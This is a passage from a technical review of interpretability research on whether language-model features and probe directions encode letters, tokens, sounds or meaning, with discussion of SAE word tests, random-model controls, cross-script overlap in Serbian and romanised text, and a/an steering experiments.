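With an open model, researchers can skip the tokeniser and enter token IDs directly, which lets them split the same word in different ways. They can enter "school" as "sch" + "ool" or as "s" + "chool", provided the vocabulary has those pieces. A feature for the letters "sch" should fire in both cases, on "sch" in the first split and on "chool" in the second, because those are the tokens that complete the letter sequence. A feature for the token "sch" should fire only in the first split.

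The predictions in the table ignore capitals. "Depends" means that the answer depends on whether the tokeniser makes "sch" a separate token.

| Item | Letters s-c-h | Token "sch" | Sound "sh" | Suffix "-isch" | Meaning "school" | German text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| school, in English | yes | depends | no | no | yes | no |
| escuela, in Spanish | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Schuh, in German | yes | depends | yes | no | no | yes |
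| shoe, in English | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| schmuck, in English | yes | depends | yes | no | no | no |
| schmuck, in German | yes | depends | yes | no | no | yes |
| historisch, in German | yes | depends | yes | yes | no | yes |
| historisch, in Dutch | yes | depends | no | yes | no | no |
| Tisch, in German | yes | depends | yes | no | no | yes |
| schovand, in English | yes | depends | unclear | no | no | no |
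| schoband, in English | yes | depends | unclear | no | no | no |
| scrovand, in English | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| sch + ool, in English | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| s + chool, in English | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

A single row can't identify a letter feature. The feature must fire on "historisch" in Dutch, "schovand", "schoband" and both splits of "school", but must not fire on "shoe", "escuela" or "scrovand". A feature that passes these tests in German sentences but not in English ones responds to a combination of letters and language.

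### Reading the results

Each row needs several dozen words, because any one word may have its own feature that absorbs part of the response. The words in different rows should also have similar lengths and numbers of tokens. For a word with several tokens, Huang and colleagues use the highest activation on any of them, and the same method works here.

Recording only whether a feature activates would discard much of the information in weak activations. Researchers could remove the letters of the pattern one at a time and record the activation strength at each step. As "schovand" becomes "scovand", "sovand" and "ovand", the score of the imaginary feature in the earlier worked example would fall from 4.0 to 2.3, 0.6 and −1.0, with similar steps in every language. A feature for the token "sch" should drop to nothing at the first deletion. A letter feature would do the same if it needs all three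 letters or if its SAE has a high threshold, so researchers should also look at the scores before the threshold and at the two splits of "school".

The same numbers give a simple measure of the effect of an edit:

D = (average score on words whose edit keeps "sch") − (average score on words whose edit breaks it)

The imaginary feature scores 4.0 on "schoband" and 2.3 on "scrovand", so the difference, D, is 1.7. For a letter feature, D should be clearly above zero in every language tested. A feature for German text might score higher on everything in a German sentence, but the subtraction cancels this out.

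A feature that fails to fire on an edited or invented word may still track spelling. *SubTokenTest*'s probes recovered letters less well from random strings than from normal words, so the model may not have a clear record of the letters in "schovand". Training a probe for "sch" and applying it to the same invented words would show whether the information is there. A model may also rarely have seen "school" split into "s" and "chool", so a feature's failure to fire on that split is weaker evidence than success. Splits that occur naturally, such as those of "dictionary" with and without a space before it, are a fairer test.

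### Matched features and shuffled letters

A search through a large SAE will find some features that pass a test by chance. To estimate how many, researchers can test several hundred random features on the same words, choosing features from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly as the "sch" feature. If one random feature in 1,000 passes, a search through 65,000 features should find about 65 that pass by chance.

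Comparing against randomly chosen features matters even more when testing groups of features. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random single neurons, the average F1 score was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the neurons the labels described. But when they trained a probe on 16 neurons at a time, random neurons scored 0.69 and neurons with matching labels scored 0.73. A "sch" feature that has split into several parts would need this kind of group test, and its score could look much more impressive than it is without random groups for comparison.

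Another control uses real words that contain the letters s, c and h but not the string "sch", such as English "chaos" and German "sechs" ("six"). A feature that fires on these words may be tracking the three letters separately. Real words are better than scrambled ones such as "hcsovand", which differ from normal text in too many other ways.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

A randomly initialised model has the structure of a language model but random weights. It has learned nothing about spelling, so any "spelling feature" found in it must come from the text or from the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models and compared their label scores with those of SAEs trained on normal models.

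They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in several ways. In each case, Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features per SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had very similar scores. The gap was larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

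Features in random models can get good labels because each token still starts with the same vector wherever it appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the token "sch", and a labelling model can describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell to nearly chance.

To see how specific the features were, the researchers measured how each feature's activation was spread across tokens:

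H = −Σ p_t log p_t

p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. If the feature fires on only one token, H is 0. If it fires equally on four, H is log 4, or about 1.4 using natural logarithms. In trained models, H increased in later layers. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not grow in the same way.

H gives researchers a quick first check on a supposed "sch" feature. If nearly all of the feature's activation is on the token "sch", H will be close to zero and the feature is probably a token detector. A high H doesn't prove that the feature is a letter feature, since a feature for German text would also fire on many tokens.

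The choice of random model matters for spelling. Heap and colleagues randomised the embeddings in some versions and kept the trained embeddings in another. With random embeddings, "Schule" and "school" share nothing unless they share a token, so a feature that covers many different "sch" tokens should be very unlikely. Trained embeddings contain information about letters, as Itzhak and Levy's probe showed, so a letter feature might still appear even though every later layer is random. If it did, that would suggest the spelling information comes from the embeddings, not that the feature is an artefact.

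### Replies to the random-model result

Heap and colleagues conclude that high average label scores are not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. According to a participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling pipeline was partly responsible. That seems plausible, because features for single tokens are the easiest to describe and score.

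Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a trained and a random version of Pythia-1B. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' results. But the trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing for known properties. Part of that gap comes from the models themselves, since ordinary probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model's SAEs did better on another test, which measures whether removing features affects one probe without affecting others. So some tests with known answers can distinguish trained from random models where label scores do not.

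The SAE can be randomised too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs on real models while fixing the encoder or decoder at random values, or keeping the decoder directions close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If a restricted SAE produced "sch" features that passed the word test as often as those of a fully trained SAE, passing would be weak evidence that an SAE had learned the right directions.

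Another check is to train a second SAE from a different random starting point and look for the same feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs for a randomly initialised GPT-2 could have high detection scores even though their features did not recur across SAEs. Failure to recur is only limited evidence against a feature, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of features were shared across starting points in an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the normal Llama 3 8B. If a "sch" feature has no close match in the second SAE, several features there may share its role, and the word test can be run on them as a group.

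## Changing the script while keeping the sentence

The word tests in the previous section use only the Latin alphabet. Rewriting a whole sentence in another alphabet is a bigger change that replaces every letter but keeps the meaning. A feature that depends on particular letters should then stop firing, while a feature that represents the meaning should still fire.

Researchers have used two methods to change a sentence's script while keeping its words. One is romanisation, which rewrites text from another script in Latin letters, so that Russian "книга" ("book") becomes "kniga". The other uses Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Linguists call the use of two scripts for one language digraphia.

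*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that native and romanised text have few language-associated units in common. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) found that a Serbian sentence activates mostly the same features in either alphabet, and a larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), found even more overlap. These results can all be true of the same model, because the researchers compared different sets of units.

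### Measuring overlap

All three papers use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the Latin version of a sentence activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the Cyrillic version activates 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two versions share three of the five features, so J is 0.6, even though each version shares three quarters of its features with the other.

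Jaccard similarity doesn't account for activation strength, so a feature that fires at 10 on one sentence and at 0.5 on the other counts as shared. In an SAE with a threshold, a feature just below the threshold counts as absent. The measure therefore gives very little information about weak activation on partial matches.

### Units selected for one language

Verma and colleagues did not compare everything that was active. They first selected units that fire mostly in one language or a few, using language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2024. For each neuron, LAPE starts with p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fires. It divides each share by the sum of the shares, to get p′_k, and then computes the entropy:

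LAPE = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k

A neuron that fires on 30% of Hindi tokens, 1% of Russian tokens and 1% of English tokens has an entropy of 0.28, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for a neuron that fires equally often in all three languages. Neurons with low entropy therefore favour one language. Verma and colleagues removed neurons that rarely fire in any language and, of the rest, kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

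SAE-LAPE applies the same formula to SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with two extra conditions. In at least one language, a feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. A feature belongs to every language in which it fires at least half as often as in its top language, and it is language-specific if it belongs to only one. Verma and colleagues raised the cut-off from half to 80% and also counted features that belong to two or three languages.

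These conditions rule out most of the relevant features. A "sch" feature would have to fire on one token in ten, but "sch" is much rarer than that, even in German. A feature for the letter e might be common enough, but it would also fire in English, French, Spanish and many other languages, so its entropy would be high. LAPE is therefore less likely to select letter features that generalise well across languages.

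Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Automatic labels for features in early layers mention suffixes, word stems and function words, while those for later layers mention phrases, style and topics. One feature in layer 5 apparently fires on the word "Thailand". But it had to fire on over 10% of Thai tokens to be selected, so that word probably accounts for only a small part of its activity.

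Some of these features also respond to other languages. A "Turkish" feature fires on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" feature fires strongly on Bulgarian word parts. Shared letters might explain the first response, since Turkish and the Romance languages all use the Latin alphabet, but they can't explain the second, since Japanese and Bulgarian have no script in common.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, a feature's average activation in one language minus its average in the others. In Gemma 2 2B, they found features that activate more strongly on Spanish, French, Portuguese or Vietnamese. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so these features must respond to something narrower than script, such as common words or accented letters. In six layers, the second-ranked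 French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of context by replacing the final noun in short sentences with its translation into another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after Spanish words than on its own, and activated the feature for its own language less strongly. The noun was spelled the same in both cases, so these features depend on more than the letters of the current word. The test used only five sentences per language.

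### Romanised text

Verma and colleagues romanised parallel translations in languages including Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. They made one version with accents and similar marks and one without, then selected language-associated units separately for each.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the native and romanised units was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Spanish scored higher because it already uses Latin letters. The romanised text shared almost no units with English, so changing the alphabet did not make the model process Hindi or Russian as if they were English.

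The researchers conclude that these units are tied to spelling. However, the two romanised versions also shared few units with each other, even though they differ only in their accents. "Kitāb" and "kitab" (Hindi for "book") share four of their five characters, so the overlap should have been high if individual letters drove the units. Removing an accent can change how a tokeniser splits a word, so the units may well depend on tokens.

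Another problem is that LAPE compares each language with all the others, and romanisation changed most of them at once. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example still fires on 30% of Hindi tokens after romanisation, but now also fires on 25% of Russian ones. Its entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.77, so LAPE may no longer select it, even though its response to Hindi hasn't changed.

The English results suggest that this happened. Romanisation leaves English text essentially unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues selected some English neurons with native text but not with romanised text. These neurons probably dropped out because the text in the other languages had changed. Some of the low overlap for Hindi and Russian may have the same cause.

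In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, but the overlap for SAE features stayed low in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, both rose somewhat in the middle layers. The researchers argue that tokenisation can't fully explain the result, because the separation continues well after the first layer. But different input tokens can still affect later layers, so this alone doesn't rule out tokenisation as the full explanation.

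The separation was weaker in a larger model. Average overlap was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, both far below the roughly 0.60 the researchers found when they only shuffled the words.

Perhaps the models didn't understand the romanised text. To check, Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English and scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation (BERTScore, where higher is better).

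| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The researchers take these scores as evidence that the models understand romanised text. This is convincing for Russian, and Bulgarian scores were similar, but the models clearly struggled with romanised Japanese and Urdu. Romanising Chinese also removes information, because many different characters end up with the same spelling. For most of these languages, low overlap could partly reflect poor understanding of the romanised text.

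### Shuffled words and language families

Shuffling the words of a sentence keeps the letters, the script and most of the tokens but destroys the grammar. Verma and colleagues found that most language-associated units remained associated with the same language after shuffling. Overlap was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. It was lower for Llama-3.2-1B's SAE features in several Latin-script languages, which may rely more on short sequences of words. Most of these units therefore don't depend on normal word order, but shuffling can't show whether they respond to letters, tokens or whole words.

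The researchers also tested whether a unit's average activation in each language could predict facts about that language, such as its family, syntax or sound system. Units selected in both the native and romanised text predicted these facts best. Information about language families was available from the early layers, while information about sound systems appeared mainly in the deepest ones.

These are facts about whole languages, so a unit that predicts a language's sound system does not necessarily respond to the sounds of particular words. The predictions are also less impressive than they seem, because the researchers had few languages and averaged the best score in each category. With many properties to choose from, some will match by chance.

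### Changing the selected neurons

To test whether the models use these neurons, Verma and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations on English text with their average values from Hindi, and vice versa. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A ratio above 1 in the table means perplexity rose.

| Model and text | Neurons selected in native text only | Neurons selected in both versions |
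|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, English | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hindi | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B, English | 5.21 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Hindi | 0.68 | 2.23 |

Neurons selected only in native text usually had the larger effect, sometimes because the model switched language. The ratio of 0.31, for example, comes from the small Llama model switching from Hindi to English, which it predicts more easily. The paper interprets these results inconsistently. Its main text says that neurons unaffected by changes of script or word order matter most for generating text, while its appendix says that neurons not tied to script are not causally important. The Llama figures fit the appendix better, and the Gemma figures are mixed.

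These effect sizes are hard to interpret because the published ratios and differences imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of roughly 2,400 on English, far too high for a working model on ordinary prose.

In another experiment, the researchers switched off the neurons that had survived word shuffling. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised perplexity on Hindi by a factor of 2.8, while switching off random neurons had little effect. In Llama-3-8B, however, switching off the surviving neurons slightly lowered perplexity on English.

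The most interesting result for spelling is that the models began to mix scripts within a word. Llama-3.2-1B wrote the name Lockwood as "लockwood", with a Hindi letter for the "L". It also wrote the Hindi word for "tenants", "किरायेदारों" (kirayedaron), as "किरायedarों", with the Latin letters "edar" in the right place. To continue the spelling correctly after changing script, the model must have some information about how Hindi and Latin spellings correspond. This information could be about letters, sounds or familiar ways of spelling these words. The paper prints only selected examples.

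### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian avoids some of the problems with romanised text, because its Cyrillic and Latin alphabets are both in everyday use and a program can convert Cyrillic to Latin without changing a word. Karne's first study used 30 groups of short sentences. Each group had an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian alphabets. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded every SAE feature that was active at the last token.

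| Serbian sentences compared | Average, all models | 270M model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two alphabets | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, both in Latin | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different alphabets | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that features reflect meaning more than spelling, because switching the alphabet changed the active features less than rephrasing the sentence did. This difference held on average and in the three largest models, but in the smallest model, switching the alphabet had the larger effect.

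As the models got bigger, the overlap for matching sentences rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell by half. The gap between the two grew from 0.08 to 0.44. The smallest model may therefore have represented little of a sentence's meaning in either alphabet.

The follow-up adds Russian and uses 300 sentences from news articles, textbooks and travel guides, with paraphrases checked by native speakers. It covers every layer of the 27B model, using SAEs with 16,384 features. Average overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian alphabets, 0.63 between English sentences and their paraphrases, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic. Overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

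About 22 features were active per sentence in a middle layer, so two versions of a sentence with a Jaccard similarity of 0.73 share about 19 features, and each has about three of its own. Those three could include features for Cyrillic text, for a particular token or for a letter.

The Cyrillic sentences had about 15% more tokens than the Latin ones, so Karne also checked whether token count affected the result. The difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap, which is good evidence that token count isn't driving the result. The particular tokens in the sentences could still affect it.

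### The full stop at the end

Both Serbian studies read features only at the last token, and neither says what that token is. The complete English sentences printed in the follow-up all end in a full stop or a closing quotation mark. Converting Cyrillic to Latin does not change punctuation, so in most pairs the last token is probably the same punctuation mark in both alphabets.

This contradicts the first study's claim that the two alphabets share no tokens, at least at the one position it measures. Some of the overlap could come from features for full stops or the ends of sentences. But unrelated sentences probably end in the same marks and still overlap much less, so punctuation can't explain the whole result.

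The follow-up contains some evidence that features for form matter. In layer 16, Karne found 4,777 cases of a feature firing on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Of these, 1,072 (22%) involved features whose labels described content, compared with 48% in layer 53. Many of the other labels described formatting, particular tokens or other aspects of form. At a full stop, punctuation is a likely reason for the overlap.

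The choice of token matters even more for letter features. A feature for "š" should fire on the token that contains the letter, such as part of "škola", but not on the full stop several words later. Such features could be common in Gemma and still hardly affect the overlap in either study.

Averaging over all tokens would include them. Karne tried this and the results ranked in the same order, with the highest overlap between the two alphabets, but the averages varied erratically from layer to layer. Averaging over a sentence would also make a feature that fires on a single letter hard to notice. A better test would read the features at every token and compare the two versions word by word.

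### Labels that fail in Serbian

Even when overlap is high, a shared feature may work better in some languages than in others. The follow-up tests this using features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels describe content. If the label is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often the features failed to fire on the Serbian sentence, with the English paraphrase and the Russian original for comparison.

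| Layer | English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian text about four times as often as English text, and Cyrillic script about 1.35 times as often as Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "musical instruments" fired on a sentence about using a bow in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

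Karne suggests that the amount of training text is the cause. English makes up roughly 40–45% of web pages, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script. The ranking of the miss rates fits this explanation, though the study does not vary the training data.

The comparison with English exaggerates the gap, because Karne chose features that already fired on the English original. Comparing the two alphabets is fairer, since neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. It is also more relevant here, because the words and meaning are identical in both, so the extra misses in Cyrillic must come from the script or its tokens.

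A miss doesn't always mean that the feature failed to recognise its concept. Karne inspected 60 misses and found that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on English and Russian text for some reason the label didn't cover. The test also reads only the last token. The "musical instruments" feature may have fired on the Cyrillic word for "bow" but stopped firing by the full stop, which the test would count as a miss. Its score at the full stop could also have been just below the SAE's threshold.

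These features respond to both alphabets most of the time, so they are not letter features. But the results show that script can affect a feature that mainly tracks something else. A feature that fires less often in Cyrillic is therefore not necessarily orthographic.

### Why the overlaps differ

The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Verma and colleagues | Karne's two studies |
|---|---|---|
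| Text | Native script and romanised | Serbian in two everyday alphabets |
| Units compared | Units that favour one to three languages | All active features |
| Position | All tokens | Last token |
| Models | Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 | Gemma 3, and Llama 3.1 in the follow-up |
| Activations | MLP layers | The running vector to which each layer adds |

The choice of units could by itself produce the whole disagreement. Suppose a sentence activates 20 features in each alphabet, of which 18 are the same and two respond only to that alphabet. The overlap is 18/22, or 0.82, across all features, but zero among the features that respond to only one alphabet. Researchers could therefore conclude that script divides the model if they studied only those features, or that it hardly matters if they studied them all.

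How familiar the text is probably matters too. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, but rarely in the form that a conversion program produces. Karne points out that romanisation therefore makes text less familiar as well as changing its letters. But unfamiliarity can't easily explain the Russian result, because the larger models translated romanised Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, yet Verma and colleagues still found low overlap.

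The difference in models accounts for part of the gap. Karne's follow-up repeated the Serbian comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and found an overlap of 0.48 instead of 0.73. That is closer to the 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, a very similar model, but still almost twice as high. The SAEs also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop from 0.73.

Two experiments, which nobody appears to have published, would help to separate these explanations. The first would apply LAPE to Serbian in both alphabets, treating them as two languages. The second would measure the overlap of all active features between native and romanised Russian. If the choice of units is the main cause, the first experiment should give low overlap and the second high overlap, whatever the text.

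### A test for letters in two alphabets

None of these studies tests individual letters, so neither high nor low overlap can settle whether a model has letter features. Serbian would suit such a test well. Researchers could write words with and without "š" in both alphabets and record a feature's highest activation on any token of each word.

| The feature tracks | Latin, with š | Latin, without š | Cyrillic, with ш | Cyrillic, without ш |
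|---|---|---|---|---|
| the letter š | yes | no | no | no |
| the sound "sh" | yes | no | yes | no |
| Latin script | yes | yes | no | no |
| the Serbian language | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Serbian spelling could help distinguish a feature for a sound from one that matches letters across the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The Latin alphabet writes the sound in the middle of "canyon" with two letters, as in "konj" ("horse"), but Cyrillic uses one, as in "коњ". A feature that responds to either Latin "n" or Cyrillic "н" should fire on "konj" but not on "коњ", while a feature for the plain sound "n" should fire on neither.

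## Changing spelling, sound and grammar information inside the model

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers keep the text the same, change the model's activations and check whether the output changes. Rewriting a sentence in another alphabet shows only whether the feature still fires. Most of the activation experiments deal with sound or grammar rather than letters, but they are relevant here because a feature for a sound or a grammatical ending is easy to mistake for a letter feature.

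### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes something inside the model, such as a feature, usually by setting it to zero, as Chanin and colleagues did with the feature for "short". Steering sets a feature to a strength the researcher chooses, or adds a direction to the model's activations.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Find a rhyme for clean" and "Find a rhyme for track". The researcher runs the model on both, copies the activation of one component from the "track" run into the "clean" run, and measures how much this shifts the answer towards a rhyme for "track". If the shift is large, that component carries information about the rhyme.

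Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow for a model with thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ (slope of the output score with respect to the activation) × (change in the activation)

If the slope is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes as the activation falls.

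### Words whose spelling and sound disagree

The English article "an" comes before vowel sounds, not vowel letters, so English has "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, used such exceptions to separate spelling from sound. (Allomorphs are alternative forms of a word or ending, such as "a" and "an".)

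They collected tokens that follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia and kept those that take the same article at least 95% of the time. For each of three small models, they trained a linear classifier to predict the article from the token's embedding. The training set contained about 9,000 tokens whose first letter correctly predicts the article, such as "banana" and "apple". The test set contained only exceptions, so a classifier that had learned to detect vowel letters would get every one wrong.

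| Model | Exceptions correct | Exceptions missed | Accuracy on ordinary words after removing the direction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41 of 41 | none | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 of 41 | heir, honors | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 49 of 50 | hei | 51.7% | 56.9% |

The direction each classifier found is therefore not a direction for vowel letters, though it would be easy to mislabel as one. In Llama, the rule "starts with a, e, i, o or u" gives the right article for 8,934 of the 8,975 tokens (99.5%). A feature aligned with this direction would pass almost any test of the label "starts with a vowel letter" unless the test included words like "hour".

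The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment. If d is the direction that the classifier found, with length 1, and e is a token's embedding, then

e′ = e − (e · d) d

is the same embedding with that direction removed. Kim and Lee trained a new classifier on these altered embeddings, and it did worse than chance on ordinary words. A small neural network, which can find more complex patterns, fell from 98–100% to 49–54% on the exceptions. They conclude that the embeddings store the distinction in a single direction.

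That may be too strong. Scores well below chance suggest that the removal distorted the test, possibly because Kim and Lee fitted d to the same words they used to test the new classifier. It is also surprising that no spelling information was left to help the classifier, because every ordinary word that begins with a vowel sound also begins with a vowel letter, and probes can recover many letters from embeddings.

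### An invented token with an adjustable direction

A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Kim and Lee also tested whether the models use d to choose an article. They based the test on the "wug test", in which English speakers form the plural of an invented word such as "wug". Because the word is invented, speakers can't have memorised its plural, so they must be applying a pattern.

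The researchers sampled 500 artificial embeddings with the same average and spread as those of real words. From each, they removed the d component and then added back a chosen amount, α:

z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

They assigned each embedding to an unused token, put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", and asked the model to translate it into English. Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "an", so the sentence doesn't show which one the translation needs.

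Almost all the invented tokens got "a" when α was typical of words that begin with a consonant sound, and most got "an" when it was typical of words that begin with a vowel sound. Nothing else about the token had changed, so the models do use this direction, even for tokens they have never encountered. The preference for "a" was stronger, probably because "a" is much more common in English.

### How a model chooses before it reaches the noun

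A language model writes "a" or "an" before the noun. To test whether the model already encodes a noun at that point, Kim and Lee used FutureLens, a method that trains a linear map from the model's activation at one position to its final activation at the next. They applied the map just before the article. In late layers, the word that actually followed the article was among the map's top five predictions up to about 90% of the time, much more often than for randomly chosen positions.

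They then used the reverse of the map to find the direction corresponding to d in the activation before the article, and replaced the component in that direction with its average value for the other article. At the best layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the models' choices. In Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than twenty times larger, it flipped 86%.

These figures apply only to easy cases. The researchers kept an example only if the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the next word, so the model always had a clear noun to predict. It may choose the article in a different way when several nouns are plausible.

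*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying features. In Qwen-3 (14B), it finds that features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", influence the choice of article. Changing the strength of these features changes the probability of the correct article. In a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the features for the upcoming noun activate on the English word. A feature that helps to choose a Spanish article may therefore be unrelated to Spanish spelling.

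### Is the direction really about sound?

Kim and Lee describe d as a phonological direction, meaning one that represents sound. But they labelled words by whether *a* or *an* came before them in Wikipedia, rather than using a pronouncing dictionary. The direction could instead represent "this word follows *an*", which a model can learn separately for each word without learning anything about sound.

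The design of the three models makes this quite likely. Each uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. To give "apple" and "hour" high scores after "an", training has to make their vectors similar in some way, which a shared direction would do. The invented tokens show that the models apply the direction generally, but not what it represents.

In another experiment, Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound. Changing α had a much weaker and less consistent effect on the answers than on the choice of article. Kim and Lee interpret this as a gap between the information a model uses to write and the information it uses to answer questions about language. The weaker effect would also be expected if d represents the article.

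French could help to show whether a direction represents a word's initial sound or the article it takes. "Héros" ("hero") and "héroïne" ("heroine") both begin with a silent h and the same vowel sound, but they take different forms of the article, as in "le héros" and "l'héroïne". A direction should separate the two words if it represents the article, but not if it represents the sound.

### One direction for each language

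Kim and Lee repeated the invented-token test in four other languages. In each one, moving the token along the learned direction changed the form the model preferred.

| Language | Forms | What the choice depends on | Does spelling show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | object endings "eul" and "reul" | whether the noun ends in a consonant | yes |
| Turkish | "-de/-te" and "-da/-ta" ("at" or "in") | whether the last vowel is front or back | nearly always |
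| Italian | "un" and "uno" ("a") | the consonants that begin the noun | nearly always |
| French | "le/la" and "l'" ("the") | whether the noun begins with a vowel sound | yes, except for some words with h |

The study shows that models in five languages solve this kind of problem in a similar way, but not that one feature works in all five. It does not test whether a direction transfers between languages. Each language has its own model and classifier, and directions from different models can't be compared without first matching up the models' activations.

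There is also little reason to expect most of these directions to transfer, since a vowel at the end of a Turkish noun is unrelated to a vowel at the start of an English word. French and English are the best pair to try. A researcher could use English words to find d in a multilingual model, then steer the choice between "le" and "l'" with it. The test would have to leave out words such as "important", which have the same spelling and probably the same token in both languages.

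The Korean, Turkish and Italian results also don't separate sound from spelling. A Korean syllable block shows whether the syllable ends in a consonant, so a letter feature could produce the same result as a sound feature. Only the English results include a test on exceptions.

The forecasting result did carry over to the two languages in which the article comes before the noun. The same intervention flipped 75% of choices in the French model and 66% in the Italian model.

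### Changing a vowel

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B to predict which of 44 English speech sounds (phonemes) a word contains. It predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe trained on random embeddings.

English letters indicate many sounds well, so a probe for sound could score well by detecting letters. The study does not separately test words with misleading spellings, such as "hour". Its probe score is therefore weaker evidence for sound than Kim and Lee's result is against spelling.

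The probe also provides a direction for each phoneme, which McLaughlin and colleagues used for steering. They gave the model a word to rhyme and changed its embedding, e, to

e + c(μ − ξ)

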